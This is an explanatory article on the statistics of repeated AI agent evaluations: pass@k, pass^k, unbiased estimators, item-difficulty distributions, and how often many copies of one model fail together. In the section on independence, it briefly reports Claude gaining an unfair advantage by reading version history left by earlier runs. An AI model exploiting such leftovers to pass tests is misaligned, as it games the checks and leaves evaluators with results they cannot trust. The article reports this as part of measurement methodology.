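# Pass@k, pass^k and the distribution of per-item success probabilities

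## Repeated runs and the scores computed from them

Pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k") are two scores for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. To compute both, evaluators run the agent several times on every task in a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks, and record which attempts succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks.

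Developers mostly use these scores to judge how capable or dependable a single agent is. But a company that deploys a model runs many copies of it at once, and if one copy fails in a situation, the others may well fail in it too. The scores also bear on how often many copies all fail in the same situation. Can anyone work that out from published scores?

### Items, runs and grading

An item is one test task or situation, which the evaluator presents identically in every run. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one item, and a grader, usually a program, marks it as a success or a failure. (Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these a "task" and a "trial".) Graders for agents tend to check what the agent did, regardless of what it told the user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer service staff for a simulated shop and a simulated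 airline. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the information the customer needed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to 507 office tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and access requests. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every item, and counted a run as a failure if it failed any of the item's checks.

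An agent can get different results on the same item from one run to the next. A language model chooses each token, or word fragment, by a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with ten runs per item in each configuration. The benchmark score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness, because rounding and the batching of requests on the servers still differ from run to run. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

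Each item has a per-item success probability, p, which is the chance that a single run succeeds on it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) treats p as a fixed but unknown property of the model and the problem together. It can vary widely within one benchmark. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, on 164 Python problems. Their three example problems have p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

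An item's p depends on the whole set-up. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model scored 6 points higher on a benchmark of command-line tasks when engineers lifted the limits on computing resources. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on another benchmark after researchers repaired faulty grading and made the software around the model less restrictive. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The p values change with temperature, so a published curve that uses the best temperature at each k does not describe any single agent.

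The evaluator runs an item n times, counts c successes, and uses c/n to estimate p, which can't be observed directly. The example here is an invented benchmark of five items, each run 20 times.

| Item | Successes in 20 runs (c) | Observed rate (c/n) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 |
| B | 19 | 0.95 |
| C | 10 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0.00 |

The average of the last column, 0.51, estimates pass@1, the chance that one run on a randomly chosen item succeeds. The rates for individual items are less certain than they appear. Item E may be impossible for the agent, or it may resemble the hardest of the three Codex problems, because an item with p = 0.005 fails 20 times in a row about 90% of the time.

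### Where the two scores come from

Pass@k grew out of code generation. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translates pseudocode into C++. They reported its "success rate at B", the share of test programs for which it found a working translation within B tries. The rate rose from about 25% with one try to 44.7% with a hundred. Those tries were candidates from a search, taken in order from most to least probable. Chen and colleagues instead drew independent samples from the model, as pass@k now assumes. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

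A programmer with a good set of tests can achieve that second figure, because the tests identify a sample that works. Without tests, the extra samples are much less useful. For a further-trained version of Codex, at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of problems, while the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability was correct for 44.5%.

Customer service rarely has such a test, and each customer gets one run. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for this setting. Their best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

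The gap between the two scores remains wide in newer agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop computing tasks (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026). The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. By subtraction, it never succeeded on about 22% and had mixed results on about 42%.

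### Independence for a given item

Both scores, as originally defined, assume that runs are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given item, knowing the result of one run does not change the probability that another succeeds. Under this assumption, k runs on an item with success probability p all succeed with probability p^k and all fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

Runs are independent for a given item, but not when the item is unknown. Suppose the observed rates in the table are the true probabilities, and someone picks an item at random without looking at which one it is. The first run fails with probability 0.49. If it does fail, the item is probably one of the hard ones, and the probability that a second run also fails rises to 0.84. The failures are correlated because both runs use the same item, even though neither run influences the other.

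Real test set-ups can break conditional independence, in either direction. Anthropic describes evaluations in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs, and it warns that a memory shortage can crash several runs at once. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that success rates drift with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic. Runs from the same busy hour would then fail together for reasons unrelated to the item. The usual precaution is to reset everything between runs. Li and colleagues restore the database and open a fresh session for every attempt, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the estimators below on the condition that earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones.

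### Estimating the scores by counting subsets

An evaluator could run each item exactly k times and record whether any run succeeded. That gives a fair estimate of pass@k but a noisy one, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them for every k up to 100. The method is to count. Take an item with n runs and c successes, and list every possible subset of k runs. The list has C(n, k) entries, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these subsets, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates for the item are the corresponding shares of the list:

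- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, when k = 2, four runs of an item form six pairs. If three of the runs succeed, three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that item is one half. No pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. The evaluator then averages each estimate over items.

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any one subset is k runs on the item, so the probability that all of them succeed is p^k. The estimate is an average over all the subsets, with a 1 for each all-success subset and a 0 for each of the others, so each term has expected value p^k. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the things averaged overlap, as these subsets do, so the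 estimate also has expected value p^k. The same argument with failures gives (1 − p)^k. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), a paper on predicting the accuracy of classifiers, notes that it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator of p^k.

The method needs k to be no larger than n, since 20 runs contain no subset of 21. No unbiased estimator of p^k exists when k is larger than n, as *How many faces can be recognized?* also states. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any function of c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and p^k has a higher degree than that when k exceeds n. Estimating pass^100 from 20 runs therefore requires fitting a model of how p varies across items, and the estimate depends on that model's assumptions.

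An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate for a single item. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula puts pass^8 at 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper takes too literally as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If p is 0.8, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The estimator gives 0 for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten, and these values average 17% only over many repeated sets of 10 runs. The estimates become useful when the evaluator averages them over many items.

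### The bias of using the observed rate

A simpler approach substitutes c/n for p, which gives (c/n)^k for pass^k and 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for pass@k. These are the plug-in estimators, and both are biased. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) report in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that the pass^k estimate is too high on average. The pass@k estimate is too low on average, and Chen and colleagues found that some of this bias remained even with more than five times as many samples as k.

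Plugging in c/n for the success probability gives a biased estimate because it amounts to drawing k runs from the pool of n with replacement, so the same run can be drawn more than once. Repeated draws of one run always have the same outcome, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is, in both success and failure.

Item B in the table shows how large the effect can be. With 19 successes in 20 runs, it contributes 0.95^20 = 0.36 to the plug-in pass^20 but 0 to the unbiased estimate, because the only subset of 20 runs includes the failure. If p is truly 0.95, the agent succeeds in all 20 runs in 36% of experiments. The unbiased estimator gives 1 in those experiments and 0 in the rest, so it averages to the correct value of 0.36. The plug-in estimator also gives 1 for a perfect record, but it gives a positive score to records with some failures too, which raises its average to 0.52.

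For the five items together, the two methods give the following.

| Score | Unbiased | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| pass^5 | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| pass@20 | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| pass^20 | 20.0% | 27.2% |

The choice makes little difference at k = 5, but at k = 20, where k equals the number of runs, it changes pass^20 by more than seven points.

Published tables contain gaps of this size. Li and colleagues chose to report the plug-in pass^20 because the unbiased version is zero for every item with fewer than k successes and so separates weak models poorly. That is a fair reason, but they give GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, although it passed all 20 runs on only 128 of the 507 items, or 25.2%. Grok-4.3 gets 0.72%, although it didn't pass all 20 runs on any item. The figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is exactly the share of items on which it passed all 20 runs (241 of 507). A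 plug-in value should be higher, since the model also had mixed results on 160 items and passed about 60% of the runs on them. The column thus appears to mix the two estimators, and readers comparing models are better off using the number of items each model passed in all 20 runs, which the same table lists.

### Moments

The success probability p of a randomly chosen item is a random variable, and its distribution reflects how many items are easy, middling or hard for the agent. A moment is the average of a power of p. The first moment, E[p], is the mean, and the third, E[p^3], is the average of p cubed. Higher moments also depend on how p is spread. If every item has p = 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the third moment is 0.125. If half the items have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0, the mean is still 0.5, but the third moment is also 0.5.

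In Li and colleagues' data, Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra come close to this contrast. Their pass@1 scores are almost the same, 57.37% and 58.31%, but Kimi-K3 passed all 20 runs on 68 items, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 231. Kimi-K3 failed all 20 runs on 31 items, and GPT-6 Astra on 147.

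## One distribution behind all the scores

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are averages over a single item distribution. To derive them, pick an item at random. One run on it succeeds with probability p, and the average over all possible picks is

pass@1 = E[p].

Now run the agent k times on that item. Independent runs all succeed with probability p^k, as before, and the average over items is the k-th moment of the distribution:

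pass^k = E[p^k].

All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one run succeeds, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k].

These formulas take the power before averaging. Averaging first gives E[p]^k, the chance of k successes in a row when every run gets a new random item. If we again treat the observed rates in the previous section's five-item benchmark as the true probabilities, three runs on the same random item all succeed with probability 39.7%, compared with 0.51^3, or 13.3%, for three runs on separately chosen items.

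### Converting one curve into the other

The binomial theorem expands (1 − p)^k into powers of p. Averaging each term over items turns the powers into pass^1, pass^2 and so on, where pass^1 is the same as pass@1. The result is an alternating sum:

pass@k = C(k, 1) pass^1 − C(k, 2) pass^2 + C(k, 3) pass^3 − … ± pass^k

The last sign is plus if k is odd and minus if k is even. The reverse formula comes from writing p as 1 − (1 − p) and expanding in the same way. It has the same coefficients, with the two scores swapped:

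pass^k = C(k, 1) pass@1 − C(k, 2) pass@2 + C(k, 3) pass@3 − … ± pass@k

For k = 2 this gives pass^2 = 2 pass@1 − pass@2, which can also be derived by counting successes. Two runs on an item produce 2 pass@1 successes on average. Pass@2 counts one success whenever at least one run succeeds, so the difference is the probability that both runs succeed. In the five-item benchmark, pass@1 is 51% and pass@2 is 58.75%, so pass^2 is 2 × 51% − 58.75% = 43.25%. Averaging p^2 over the five items gives the same figure.

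Pass@1 and pass@2 together also give the variance of p, which measures how much difficulty differs between items. The variance equals pass^2 minus the square of pass@1. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) derives the equivalent result for failures: two runs on a random item both fail with probability (1 − pass@1)^2 plus the variance.

The values of pass@1 through pass@k therefore determine pass^1 through pass^k, and vice versa. The conversion requires every value up to k, so pass@20 alone does not determine pass^20.

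### Two agents with the same average

Agent A has p = 0.5 on every item. Agent B has p = 0 on half the items and p = 1 on the other half.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 75% | 50% |
| pass^2 | 25% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% |

The k = 2 formula holds for both A (100 − 75 = 25) and B (100 − 50 = 50). At k = 10, A's scores are almost as far apart as they can be, while B's are unchanged, because more runs don't affect the result on an item whose outcome is certain.

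These agents are the two extremes for a given mean of p. Polson and Zantedeschi show that when the mean is m, the chance that k runs all fail can take any value from (1 − m)^k to 1 − m. Pass@k therefore lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and by the same argument pass^k lies between m^k and m. An agent with the same p on every item has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k for its mean p.

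As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of items with p above 0, and pass^k falls towards the share with p equal to 1. For the GPT-5-based desktop agent of the previous section, pass@10 was about 78% and pass^10 about 36%. Anthropic writes that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%, but this holds only for agents like A. Anthropic also gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate that passes three trials in a row 42% of the time. This is correct for a single task, but if 75% is an average over a benchmark, pass^3 can be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

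Training can make an agent that resembles A more like B. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Earlier experiments found that RLVR often raises pass@k at small k and lowers it at large k. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, attribute this to polarisation, in which training moves the probability of success towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 on two problems, and training moves one to 0.9 and the other to 0. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to 45%, while average pass@10 falls from 97% to 50%.

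### Why rounded scores do not convert

The conversion formula is exact, but its coefficients grow quickly with k. At k = 20 the largest is C(20, 10) = 184,756. The terms alternate in sign and nearly cancel, leaving a result between 0 and 1, so a tiny error in any input can produce an error larger than the result itself. If a table rounds each pass@ value to the nearest 0.1 percentage points, each is off by up to 0.05 points, and the formula multiplies these errors by the coefficients.

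| k | Largest coefficient | Largest possible error in pass^k, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 252 | 51 |
| 20 | 184,756 | 52,429 |

Agent A is a concrete example of this error. Its pass@k values are 50.0%, 75.0%, 87.5%, 93.8% and so on, rounding to 100.0% from k = 11 onwards. With these rounded values, the formula gives a pass^20 of 6,848%, while the true value is about one in a million. To guarantee a result within 0.1 percentage points, all 20 inputs would have to be correct to about nine decimal places.

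No method can reliably recover pass^k from a rounded pass@k curve, because rounding removes the information needed. Suppose one agent has p = 0.96 on every item, and another has p = 1 on a third of the items and p = 0.94 on the rest. Rounded to 0.1 points, both have a pass@1 of 96.0%, a pass@2 of 99.8%, and a pass@k of 100.0% from k = 3 on, but their pass^20 scores are 44% and 53%. Whether an agent succeeds at an item always or nearly always has a large effect on pass^20 but little effect on pass@k, since two or three runs almost always include a success either way.

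An evaluator who has the raw success counts from n runs per item can avoid the problem by computing both scores directly, counting subsets of the runs for every k up to n. These estimates also satisfy the conversion formula exactly, because the sampling errors at different k come from the same runs and cancel. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the distribution of these counts carries the same information as the first n moments of the distribution of per-item success probabilities.

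### Cover@τ

Repeated runs can also be reported by describing the item distribution directly. *BEYOND PASS@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of items whose success probability p is at least τ. A low τ gives the share of items the agent solves at least occasionally, and a high τ gives the share it solves dependably. Agent A has Cover@τ of 100% up to τ = 0.5 and 0% beyond it, while agent B has 50% at every τ above 0.

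Dragoi and colleagues compared training methods for a language model on integration problems. GRPO led KL-Cov by 66.0% to 62.0% at τ = 0.2, but KL-Cov led by 56.3% to 48.7% at τ = 0.8. Their pass@1 scores, 59.7% and 58.6%, barely reflected this difference.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The proof starts with one item. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 0 at p = 0 and has the derivative k(1 − p)^(k−1). It therefore equals the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) over τ from 0 to p. The integral can run over all thresholds from 0 to 1 instead, if a factor of 1 for τ up to p and 0 above it switches off the rest. Averaged over items, this factor becomes the share of items with p at least τ, which is Cover@τ. So

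pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) integrate to 1 and are the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution. We can simulate a run by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and counting a success if it is at most p. At least one of k runs succeeds exactly when the smallest of the k draws is at most p, and this smallest draw follows Beta(1, k). Pass@k is therefore the average of Cover@τ over thresholds drawn from Beta(1, k), which tend to be lower for larger k. For k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. For k = 10 half of the weight lies below τ = 0.067, and for k = 100 half lies below 0.007.

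Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@τ more informative than pass@k. They prove that if one agent has at least as high a Cover@τ as another at every threshold, it also has at least as high a pass@k at every k. The converse is false, since agent A has a higher pass@k than agent B for every k above 1, but B has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5.

The claim is right for any single k, since one number cannot determine the whole Cover@τ curve. It is wrong for the complete pass@k curve over all k, because that curve determines the distribution of per-item success probabilities and therefore Cover@τ at every threshold.

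Cover@τ also has a practical drawback, because no finite number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of it. As the previous section explained, unbiased estimates from n runs exist only for averages of polynomials in p, and Cover@τ averages a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at τ. Dragoi and colleagues use the observed rate c/n in place of p. With ten runs per item, an item with p = 0.78 would then be counted as reaching a threshold of 0.8 about 62% of the time.

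### The Hausdorff moment theorem

The pass@k values for all k together give every moment of the item distribution. Felix Hausdorff showed in 1921 that no two different distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 have all their moments in common, so the full curve fixes the item distribution.

The success counts give an intuition for why the moments of p determine the item distribution. The chance of exactly c successes in n runs on a random item is C(n, c) E[p^c (1 − p)^(n−c)]. Multiplying out the powers leaves only moments up to the n-th, so the moments determine the distribution of success counts. As n grows, the observed rate c/n on each item approaches that item's p, and the distribution of observed rates approaches the item distribution. Polson and Zantedeschi mention another argument, that the moments give the average of every polynomial in p, and polynomials can approximate any continuous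 function on the interval as closely as desired. The bounded interval is essential because different distributions on the whole number line can share all their moments. The log-normal distribution is the standard example.

Hausdorff's theorem also specifies which sequences of numbers can be moments. Every average E[p^a (1 − p)^b], calculated from the sequence, must be at least 0. For example, pass^1 − 2 pass^2 + pass^3 is the chance of a success followed by two failures on a randomly chosen item, so it cannot be negative. If exact scores violate any of these conditions, they cannot all belong to one agent on one set of items.

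The theorem assumes exact values for infinitely many k. An evaluator with n runs per item can estimate only the first n moments, and many distributions usually fit those estimates.

### Majority vote and G-Pass@k

Other scores require at least m of the k runs to succeed, where m is between 1 and k. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines G-Pass@k with a threshold τ as the chance that at least τk of the k runs succeed, with τk rounded up to a whole number. With k = 16 and τ = 0.75, at least 12 runs must succeed. As τ approaches 0 the score becomes pass@k, and at τ = 1 it is pass^k. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure stability because users of deployed models need consistent answers, and neither a single-answer score nor pass@k measures consistency.

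Each model attempted every problem in a set of competition mathematics 48 times. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when at least half of 16 runs had to be correct and 69.5% when all 16 did. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, fell from 74.9% to 40.1%, so a large part of its 74.9% came from problems it solved often but not always.

The simulation with random draws covers these scores too. At least m of k runs succeed exactly when the m-th smallest draw is at most p. Each score is therefore an average of Cover@τ, with weights from the distribution of the m-th smallest draw, which is Beta(m, k − m + 1). For pass^k, m equals k and most of the weight lies near τ = 1. When k grows and the required share of successes stays the same, the weights concentrate around that share, and G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ. (Items with p exactly equal to τ are an exception.)

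Majority vote, or maj@k, can also be computed from the distribution of p if a correct answer needs more than half of the votes. For k = 3, at least two runs must succeed, which has probability 3p^2 − 2p^3, so maj@3 is 3 pass^2 − 2 pass^3. Dragoi and colleagues describe maj@k as equivalent to Cover@τ with τ = 0.5, but this holds only in the limit of large k. An item with p = 0.6 counts fully towards Cover@0.5, but a majority vote on it is correct 65% of the time with three runs and about 98% with 101.

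Many systems instead take the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. Suppose the correct answer comes up in 40% of runs and three wrong answers in 20% each. With enough votes, the correct answer wins even though p is below 0.5. If a single wrong answer came up in the other 60%, it would win instead. The outcome therefore depends on how the failures are divided among wrong answers, which the item distribution does not include.

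### The dispute over which score to report

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving". He compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that must land on one particular face. It succeeds 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He argues that people are not satisfied when an agent works once in ten tries, and that they often need several steps to work in a row. He accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no human in the loop, where each extra attempt costs little and greatly improves the odds.

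*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents in production, because users expect them to work on the first attempt without supervision. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also treats pass^k as the measure of production readiness. In its example, an agent that succeeds at a flight rebooking 70% of the time has a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. *The Evaluation Context Protocol* attributes nearly identical figures, 97% and about 34%, to "empirical testing", but they match 1 − 0.3^3 and 0.7^3, so they appear to be the same calculation. On a benchmark where an agent's average success rate is 70%, the gap is that wide only if the agent has the same chance of success on every item.

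Researchers who study what training adds to a model use pass@k for a different reason. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it at large k to find out whether an agent can ever solve a problem. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a model lacks a capability if exhaustive sampling never produces a solution. They treat 128 runs as exhaustive, but by their own calculation, an item with no successes in that many runs could still have a p of up to about 2.3%.

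A very large k also causes problems. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the grounds that more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck and make models harder to tell apart. Dragoi and colleagues also worry about guessing when there are few possible answers.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for products where one success is enough and pass^k for products where users need consistency. Bjarnason and colleagues call the two scores complementary.

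The choice between pass@k and pass^k can change which model ranks first. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran nine models eight times on each of 160 accounting tasks. Muse-Spark-1.1 had the highest pass@8, at 21.5%, and GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest pass^8, at 2.6%. The pass^8 ranking is uncertain because the next-best models scored 1.9%, a difference of about one task. Models can also rank differently on average accuracy and repeated success. When Li and colleagues ran OpenAI models five times on each of the short coding tasks in HumanEval+, GPT-5.6-sol had a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4 but succeeded in all five attempts on a larger share of the tasks.

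Brooker objects to pass@k because almost any agent looks good on it when k is large enough. Pass^k has the opposite problem, since a large enough k makes almost any agent look bad. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every item has a pass^500 of less than 1%. Either score is easiest to defend when k is the number of attempts someone will actually make.

People who argue for pass^k as a measure of production readiness also tend to confuse two situations. If different customers bring different requests, the share of them who get a good result is pass@1. The chance that k such requests all succeed is pass@1 to the power of k, provided the requests are independent draws from the same population as the test items. Pass^k is the chance of k successes on the same request, so it matters when many customers bring the same problem or when one customer repeats a task every day. The steps in Brooker's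 argument are usually different tasks, so pass^k does not describe them either.

Publishing the number of successes and runs for each item would settle most of the dispute, because readers could then compute whichever score suits their purpose, for any k up to the number of runs. But Bjarnason and colleagues report that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run per item. One run per item is enough to estimate E[p] but gives no information about how p varies between items, so it can't distinguish agent A from agent B.

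## What the distribution says about many copies failing together

When k copies of an agent all meet the same item, each copy's attempt is one run. All of them fail with probability q^k, where q = 1 − p is the failure probability on that item. The average over items is the joint failure rate:

joint failure rate = E[q^k] = 1 − pass@k.

A pass@k curve is thus also a curve of joint failures.

As with successes, raising the average failure rate E[q] to the power k gives the probability that all k copies fail only when the copies work on separately drawn items. When they work on the same item, (E[q])^k is too low unless every item has the same q. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies because q^k is convex for k of 2 or more, meaning that its graph bends upwards and never falls below its tangent lines. The tangent at E[q] is a straight line, so its average height over all items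 is its height at E[q], which is (E[q])^k. The average height of the curve, E[q^k], is therefore at least that large.

An estimate based on the average failure rate can be far too low. In the five-item benchmark of the first section, the average failure rate is 49%. If every item had that failure rate, the chance that 20 independent copies all fail would be 0.49^20, which is less than one in a million. But if the observed rates are the true probabilities, 20 copies all fail on a random item 22.4% of the time.

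### The correlation between two runs

To measure how strongly failures go together, pick a random item, run the agent on it twice, and mark each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Each mark has the average E[q]. The product of the two marks is 1 only if both runs fail, which happens, as the previous section showed, with probability E[q]^2 plus the variance of p. The covariance of the marks is therefore the variance of p. A single mark is always 0 or 1, so its own variance is E[q](1 − E[q]), or equally E[p](1 − E[p]). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation between two runs:

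ρ = Var(p) / (E[p](1 − E[p])).

The correlation ρ is 0 if p is the same on every item and 1 if every item has p = 0 or p = 1. In the five-item benchmark it is 0.69. After one copy fails on an item, the chance that the next one also fails rises from E[q] to E[q] + ρ(1 − E[q]). For this benchmark, that is the increase from 0.49 to 0.84 found earlier.

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between items. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured it on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. On the hardest questions, a search agent based on GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and a ρ of 0.304. With GPT-5, accuracy was 44.2% and ρ was 0.629.

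Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as good, because a single run is then a better guide to what the agent can do on each question, but it is bad for someone who hopes that one copy will succeed where another fails. How often two copies both fail also depends on the average success rate. These figures imply that two copies of the GPT-5 agent would both fail on about 47% of the hardest questions, and two copies of the GPT-4o agent on about 89%, even though the GPT-4o agent has the lower correlation.

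For more than two copies, the average and the correlation together do not determine the joint failure rate. Suppose one agent has q = 0.1 on half the items and q = 0.9 on the other half. Another has q = 0 on 32% of the items, q = 1 on 32%, and q = 0.5 on the rest. Both agents fail half of all runs, and both have a correlation of 0.64. But 20 copies of the first agent all fail on 6% of items, while 20 copies of the second all fail on 32%.

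Data on different models show a similar gap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models tested missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

### A large fleet on one item

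A company may run thousands of copies of a model. If N of them attempt the same item, which has failure probability q, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The share of copies that fail has mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/N), which is at most half a percentage point for 10,000 copies. With that many copies, the failing share is practically equal to q, so over many random items it has practically the same distribution as q.

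For a large fleet, the chance that more than 90% of the copies fail on a random item is the share of items with q above 0.9, or 1 minus Cover@0.1. The chance that all of them fail keeps falling as N grows, at a rate that depends on the items with p near 0. On some benchmarks, the decline follows a power law.

Correlation keeps the average number of failing copies at N times E[q] but changes how the failures are spread, from a few in every situation to many in some situations and none in others. Whether that is worse depends on how the damage from several failures adds up. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives an example with two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the system fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails when either is wrong, fully shared errors lower the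 failure rate from 36% to 20%.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

Two models with similar averages can differ widely in how many tasks they fail on every run. On the 507 office tasks of Li and colleagues, with 20 runs per task, Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.50% and failed all 20 runs on 106 tasks, while GPT-5.4 has a pass@1 of 65.36% and failed all 20 on 45. The table below also includes GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, the other closely matched pair.

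| Model | pass@1 | All 20 runs fail | All 20 succeed (pass^20) | All 20 fail, if independent | Correlation at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20.9% | 47.5% | 0.3 per billion | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 8.9% | 25.2% | 0.6 per billion | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 29.0% | 45.6% | 25 per billion | 0.72 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 39 per billion | 0.14 |

The published pass^20 figures appear to mix two estimators, so the pass^20 column is based on the number of tasks each model passed in all 20 runs. The independence column raises the average failure rate to the 20th power, which gives the chance that all 20 runs would fail if they were independent. For Claude Opus 5 this is 0.335^20, or about 3 in 10 billion, while the measured rate of all 20 runs failing is about one in five.

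These models rank differently on accuracy and joint failure. Kimi-K3 has the lowest pass@1 of the four and also the lowest joint failure rate. The difference in joint failure rate between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is too large to be due to the chance selection of benchmark tasks. Li and colleagues' 95% intervals for pass@20 correspond to joint failure rates of 17% to 25% for Claude Opus 5 and 6% to 12% for GPT-5.4.

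The paper's totals set a lower bound on the correlation, although it does not list the number of successes on every task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its 10,140 runs, or about 6,743. The 241 tasks it always passed account for 4,820 successes, and the 160 tasks with mixed results account for the remaining 1,923, about 12 per task. A task with c successes in 20 runs contributes c(c − 1)/380 to the unbiased estimate of pass^2. This expression is convex in c, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate is lowest, at 58.5%, when the mixed tasks all have about the same count. Subtracting the square of pass@1 (0.665² = 0.442) leaves a variance of at least 0.143, and dividing by 0.665 × 0.335 gives a correlation of at least 0.64. The same steps give a lower bound of 0.27 for GPT-5.4.

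The correlation is highest if every mixed task has either 1 or 19 successes, at about 0.93 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5 probably has the higher correlation because so many of its tasks lie at the two extremes, but the ranges overlap, so the totals cannot prove it. Its higher joint failure rate for 20 copies comes directly from the counts and does not depend on how successes are distributed among the mixed tasks.

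If 1,000 copies of Claude Opus 5 each worked on a separately drawn task, the share that failed would nearly always be within about 3 percentage points of 33.5%. If they all worked on the same randomly drawn task, that share would have a standard deviation of at least 38 points, so an operator who watched them handle one task would learn little about how they would do on the next.

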